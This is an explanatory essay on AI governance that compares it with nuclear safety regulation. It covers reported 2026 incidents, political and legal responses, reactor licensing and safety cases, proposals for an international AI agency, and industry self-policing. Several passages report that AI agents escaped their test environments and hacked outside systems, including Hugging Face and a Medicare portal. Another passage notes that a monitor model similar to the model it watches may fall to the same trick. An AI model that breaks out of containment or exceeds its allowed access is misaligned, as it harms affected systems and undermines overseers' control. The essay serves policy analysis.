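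Nobody died in the break-in, and it falls well short of a major AI accident, but politicians reacted quickly. On 23 July, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), on Lieu's website. The bill would make companies keep the technical means to slow or shut down their most advanced models in an emergency. Moran has a separate bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Lieu's office.

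In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As with Cruise, the company was faulted partly for the delay in telling the authorities.

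California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents gave the Commission a reason to use powers that a 2024 law had already granted it, effective August 2026.

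The strongest American intervention of the year came before the break-in. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that month also called for a voluntary system of government access to new models before release. The government took both measures weeks before the accident at Hugging Face, so they were not a backlash against it.

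By early December, the incidents had done little to stop AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had paused development over safety concerns, but they resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). OpenAI has released new flagship models since July. But only five months had passed, and the lawsuit and the European investigations could still lead to real restrictions.

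### A public that already dislikes AI

Americans were turning against AI before any of this happened. *The State of AI* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. In an NBC News poll that month, only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively (Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026)). In April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cited a Pew finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

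An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but one poll can't show whether the agent incidents changed anyone's mind. The biggest burst of public alarm that autumn started with a resignation. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that a September post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, introduced millions of people to the odds that AI researchers give for human extinction.

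AI has less goodwill to lose than nuclear power had before Three Mile Island. But politicians who wanted to act after an accident wouldn't have to wait for public opinion to turn against AI. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) predicted that accumulating abuses, such as privacy intrusions and biased algorithms, would bring demands for regulation. That looks more like what happened to genetically modified crops in Europe than what happened to nuclear power.

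### What AI companies expect

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe, according to the October Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They expect the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with agents escaping from a company's tests or with a criminal using a released model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

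The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. The laws they might face range from a ban on superintelligence or a pause in advanced development to a compulsory kill switch, which has support in both parties and from some companies. Curi reports that executives see no chance of regulation passing for now, and that much of their preparation is educating members of Congress to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

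They think a halt would be hard for several reasons. Congress understands the technology poorly, and both parties are divided. The economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, so slowing it could cause a downturn. People can already download capable models and misuse them, and most cybersecurity professionals think only other AI systems can defend against such misuse.

These people's companies would lose a great deal from a halt, so they have an obvious reason to describe one as impractical. Their forecast of an attack is more surprising, because it reflects badly on their own products. One Democratic aide was less sure that politics would get in the way, citing the parties' cooperation during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis.

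### Would AI be as easy to stop as nuclear power?

Utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and their customers hardly noticed. Society has no such replacement for AI, though companies could go back to employing people for some of the work. But users of a single AI product can often switch to a competitor's, so punishing one company, as California did with Cruise, causes much less disruption than punishing all of them would.

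A regulator can also stop a reactor by not licensing its site. The United States does not require AI models to be licensed, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it can force a company to withdraw a model. Data centres are more like reactors because they need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and local opponents have already blocked some of them.

Reactors also took years to build, whereas AI companies can change a model in days and train a new one in months. When Rivers reported on Waymo's two recalls, the company had already dealt with one of the faults and was working on the other. An AI company could therefore survive a suspension that would ruin the builder of a half-finished reactor. But even a few months' delay is long in AI, so the company would still fear falling behind competitors.

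Governments could close reactors after Fukushima because a few owners operated them at known sites, and several countries found it easier to shut existing reactors than to replace them. Vast numbers of people use AI models, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it to their own computers. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Closing an American lab wouldn't have removed those tools. A backlash could block new AI models much more easily than withdraw old ones.

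AI resembles nuclear power most in its organised opposition. Campaigners who fear human extinction are learning to reach a wider public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Bay Area event where a former Anthropic engineer joined a panel on how to reach it. Other people object to AI because of jobs, privacy or a data centre near their home. AI's opponents don't yet have a party like the German Greens, but some Democrats in Congress already want a pause. Coal and gas companies stood to gain from the decline of nuclear power, but an AI company's main rivals are other AI companies, which would have good reason to argue after an accident that one firm was at fault.

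## Does AI need nuclear-level safety rules, and would an accident bring good ones?

A company must convince a regulator that a nuclear reactor will be safe before running it, but the United States has no comparable requirement for releasing an AI model. Some people think it should, and some of them expect that only a disaster will bring one about.

### How a reactor gets approved

The details differ between countries, but the work goes roughly like this:

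1. The company describes the plant and the conditions it will run in, such as its site, fuel, power and staffing. An approval covers that plant and that use.
2. Engineers look for what could go wrong. They choose "design-basis accidents", such as a burst cooling pipe, which the plant must survive without harming anyone. They also trace less likely chains of failures that could end in a meltdown.
3. The regulator decides how much risk is tolerable. The NRC's working target is less than one badly damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.
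4. Designers add independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. If the metal tubes around the fuel fail, there is still a steel vessel, and then a containment building.
5. The company makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for its stated use. The regulator looks for holes in it. (The term is British, but the NRC demands a similar safety analysis.)

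The fourth step works only if the layers are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. Both should fail only one time in 10,000. But if they are in the same basement, a single flood can stop both, which is close to what happened at Fukushima. AI companies have the same problem when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to monitor it. If the two models are similar, a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

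Reactor engineers have also been too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the NRC's target rate, though only one of the five reactors was American.

### Khlaaf's challenge to AI companies

Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants before moving to AI, objects that AI companies talk about danger on a nuclear scale but don't engineer their systems to the standards used for nuclear plants. In a 2023 essay for Time, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf argued that people who compare AI to nuclear technology should accept the burdens that come with the comparison.

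Khlaaf's paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposes that developers start by specifying an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and then look for hazards within it. The paper also separates safety from alignment, because a model can do exactly what its developers intended and still hurt people. In 2025, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and AI-safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they meant replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. They want the public to decide how much risk is acceptable.

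Khlaaf is right about the AI companies' thresholds for extra safeguards. The leading companies publish lists of dangerous capabilities that would trigger these safeguards, but they chose the capabilities themselves. Knowing that a model could help a novice make a weapon also doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to die. Khlaaf is less convincing in dismissing extinction risk as speculative, since reactor engineers also had to plan for accidents that had never happened.

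AI companies also want more electricity, and Khlaaf thinks this puts the reactor rules at risk. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, Guerra and Khlaaf argue against loosening those rules to power data centres. They defend two principles that the Trump administration has told the NRC to reconsider. One is the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The other is that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. They say nobody has a well-tested replacement for either.

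They also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents. They say licensing is meant to ensure that engineers understand why the plant is safe and can explain it to others, which faster paperwork doesn't achieve. This argument holds even if newer models make fewer mistakes, because the operators still have to understand their own plant. Their claim that powering AI has no clear public benefit is more debatable, since a reactor that replaces a coal plant saves lives whoever buys the electricity. Scientists also still dispute how harmful very small doses of radiation are.

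### Can a general-purpose model have a safety case?

A reactor makes heat for electricity, while a general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and control a factory for another. Its developer therefore can't complete even the first step for every use.

AI also lacks the failure rates that nuclear engineers use. They estimate the chance of a meltdown from long records of how often valves, pumps and generators break, but a neural network has no parts with records like that. A company can test the whole model instead. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the company needs about 30,000 test uses in a row without a failure. That many tests are easy to run on a computer program, but they have to resemble real use, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Each new version of the model also needs new tests.

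This rules out a single reactor-style number for a whole model, but not a safety case for a particular job. In 2022, Khlaaf and several OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis of Codex, a model that writes computer code. A company that wants a model to help run a power grid could describe that job and its hazards in the same way. Andreessen disagrees with Khlaaf on most things, but his advice to regulate uses of AI leads to a similar approach.

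But approving uses one at a time doesn't deal with deliberate misuse. To address that, the "affirmative safety" proposals described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) would require developers to show that certain risks stay below set limits. Developers could argue that a model is incapable of the harm, or that its safeguards would hold. Incapability gets harder to argue as models improve, and safeguards can fail, as they did when agents escaped from their test environments in 2026.

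The nuclear approach may fit AI best in containment. A test environment has boundaries that engineers can describe, and its hazards include an agent reaching the internet or obtaining a password. Companies can add barriers, try to break through them, and record how often they fail, without knowing everything the model might be used for.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts." Their statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models.

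The real IAEA is much weaker than that on safety. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare their material, and inspectors count, seal and film it. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know what amount to look for.

On reactor safety, the IAEA mostly gives advice. It sends expert teams to countries that invite them, but it can't license a reactor or shut one down. Even if the agency had understood the flaws in Chernobyl's design in 1985, it couldn't have closed the plant. OpenAI's proposal combines the access that the IAEA has for nuclear material with a power over safety that the IAEA has never had.

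AI also has no equivalent of plutonium. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress how poorly the model fits. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, it changes faster than institutions do, and private companies develop most of it. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

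The closest equivalent to plutonium in AI is the advanced computer chip. A few companies make the best ones, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. Mauricio Baker concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare early. But chips aren't radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden plutonium. Running a released model also takes far fewer chips than training it did, so inspections would do more to control new models than those already released.

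Hatz thinks critics shouldn't dismiss the analogy over such differences, since learning that a nuclear policy won't work for AI is also useful. That argument is reasonable for historians, but it doesn't help anyone who has to design the agency.

In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, considered an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

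Other proposals are less demanding. In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in a letter for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

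A register of containment failures is much easier to set up than OpenAI's original idea because inspectors don't have to find a hidden substance, but it does require companies to report their own failures. President Trump and technology executives signed the main US agreement of the autumn in September, and *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

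### Would a warning shot help?

People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether a smaller accident would make governments act in time. Those who think it would often cite the Three Mile Island accident, which harmed almost nobody. In response, President Carter appointed a commission within weeks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reorganised and wrote new rules.

Luck had a lot to do with that reaction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. The television networks had little else to report that week and gave the accident 40 percent of their evening news. The plant's spokesmen repeatedly had to withdraw reassuring statements, which made the film look prophetic. A partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 attracted much less attention.

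COVID-19 is the usual counterexample to the idea that a disaster brings good safety rules. It killed more than a million Americans, but Congress never funded most of the $65 billion preparedness plan that the White House proposed in 2021. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but put off deciding the details of how to share dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. By then, the United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation.

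An accident could also lead to rules against the wrong thing. If criminals used a freely available model to attack a bank, Congress might restrict such models and ignore the agents that companies test on their own networks. Even Hiroshima didn't bring international control of nuclear technology. Hatz describes how the atomic bomb made governments seriously consider handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, but the plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

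Or there may be no warning. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction, cites an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Most people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that nothing will do the same for AI. Experts can also be badly wrong about how soon a technology will arrive. In 1939, Enrico Fermi thought a uranium chain reaction was probably impossible, and three years later he produced one.

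Yudkowsky's essay is about whether people will notice powerful AI approaching, a slightly different question from whether an accident would alarm them. The agent break-ins of 2026 did lead to bills, a lawsuit and open letters, but they don't settle the harder part of the disagreement, because a system capable of causing an irreversible disaster might not cause a smaller one first.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as quoted by Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He means an attack on the energy supply, by criminals using AI or by AI systems themselves, that brings down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He thinks the world would recover and that leaders other than Trump would take notice of the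 warning. Hinton also compared the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island, according to Madsen (2026), in *AI-godfather slår alarm*.

The prediction can be checked by the end of 2027. Hinton is less certain about the attack's effect, saying only that it "may be enough" to make people pay attention. He had already said in 2025 that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to understand the danger, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025).

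Chernobyl quickly led to one useful rule. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation two days after the explosion. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They could move that fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines for such reporting the year before. People who want good rules after an AI accident should probably write them now, since their opponents are already preparing.

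### How Three Mile Island made reactors safer

Three Mile Island also improved the way engineers think about risk. Guerra and Khlaaf describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a meltdown, a radioactive release and resulting deaths. The study had gaps, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC distanced itself from parts of it in January 1979. The accident two months later was a small leak made worse by operators, a kind of failure the study had ranked among the main dangers. Regulators around the world now use the study's method.

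The utilities made a bigger change themselves. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, as Carter's commission had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends experienced reactor staff to inspect each plant, compare it with the best ones and tell its managers what to fix. It has 300 employees and borrows about 60 more people from the industry (Gallier, in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

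American reactors ran at about 56 percent of their capacity in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor per year to fewer than one. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also required better training and control rooms. The two still didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining.

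After Three Mile Island, utilities let their peers inspect them because each could see that another's mistake might close its own reactors. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. When one company spends money on safety, it protects the whole industry's reputation. Careful companies have a reason to watch careless ones, which save that money and leave the others exposed.

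Insurance pushed in the same direction. Jack Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, argues that the law had made reactor owners insure one another, since all of them had to contribute after a large accident. But at the time each owner risked only $5 million per reactor, much less than a long shutdown would have cost. Pressure from the industry's own insurer probably matters more. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that utilities must belong to INPO to get cover from that insurer. Trout also credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action.

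That threat was essential, judging by Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had complained about the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a damning report on its management, and the top executives left.

AI companies share a reputation too. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt all of them, and that each has too little reason to prevent it. Trout wants governments to make the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers would own together and that would inspect them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

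But AI companies would have a harder time copying INPO. Electric utilities mostly served separate regions in 1979 and lost nothing by telling one another how to run a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Regulators have also tended to punish one AI company at a time, as California did with Cruise, which gives the others little reason to care how a careless competitor behaves. Companies police each other when they expect to be punished together, which is the kind of backlash they most want to avoid.

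The oil industry tried something similar after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The president's commission suggested a body modelled on INPO. Companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside their own lobbying group, which the commission had warned was too close to the industry's interests. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a 2015 talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*).

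Even the nuclear industry may have trouble sustaining its self-policing. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, but several nuclear startups are now reluctant to join, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.
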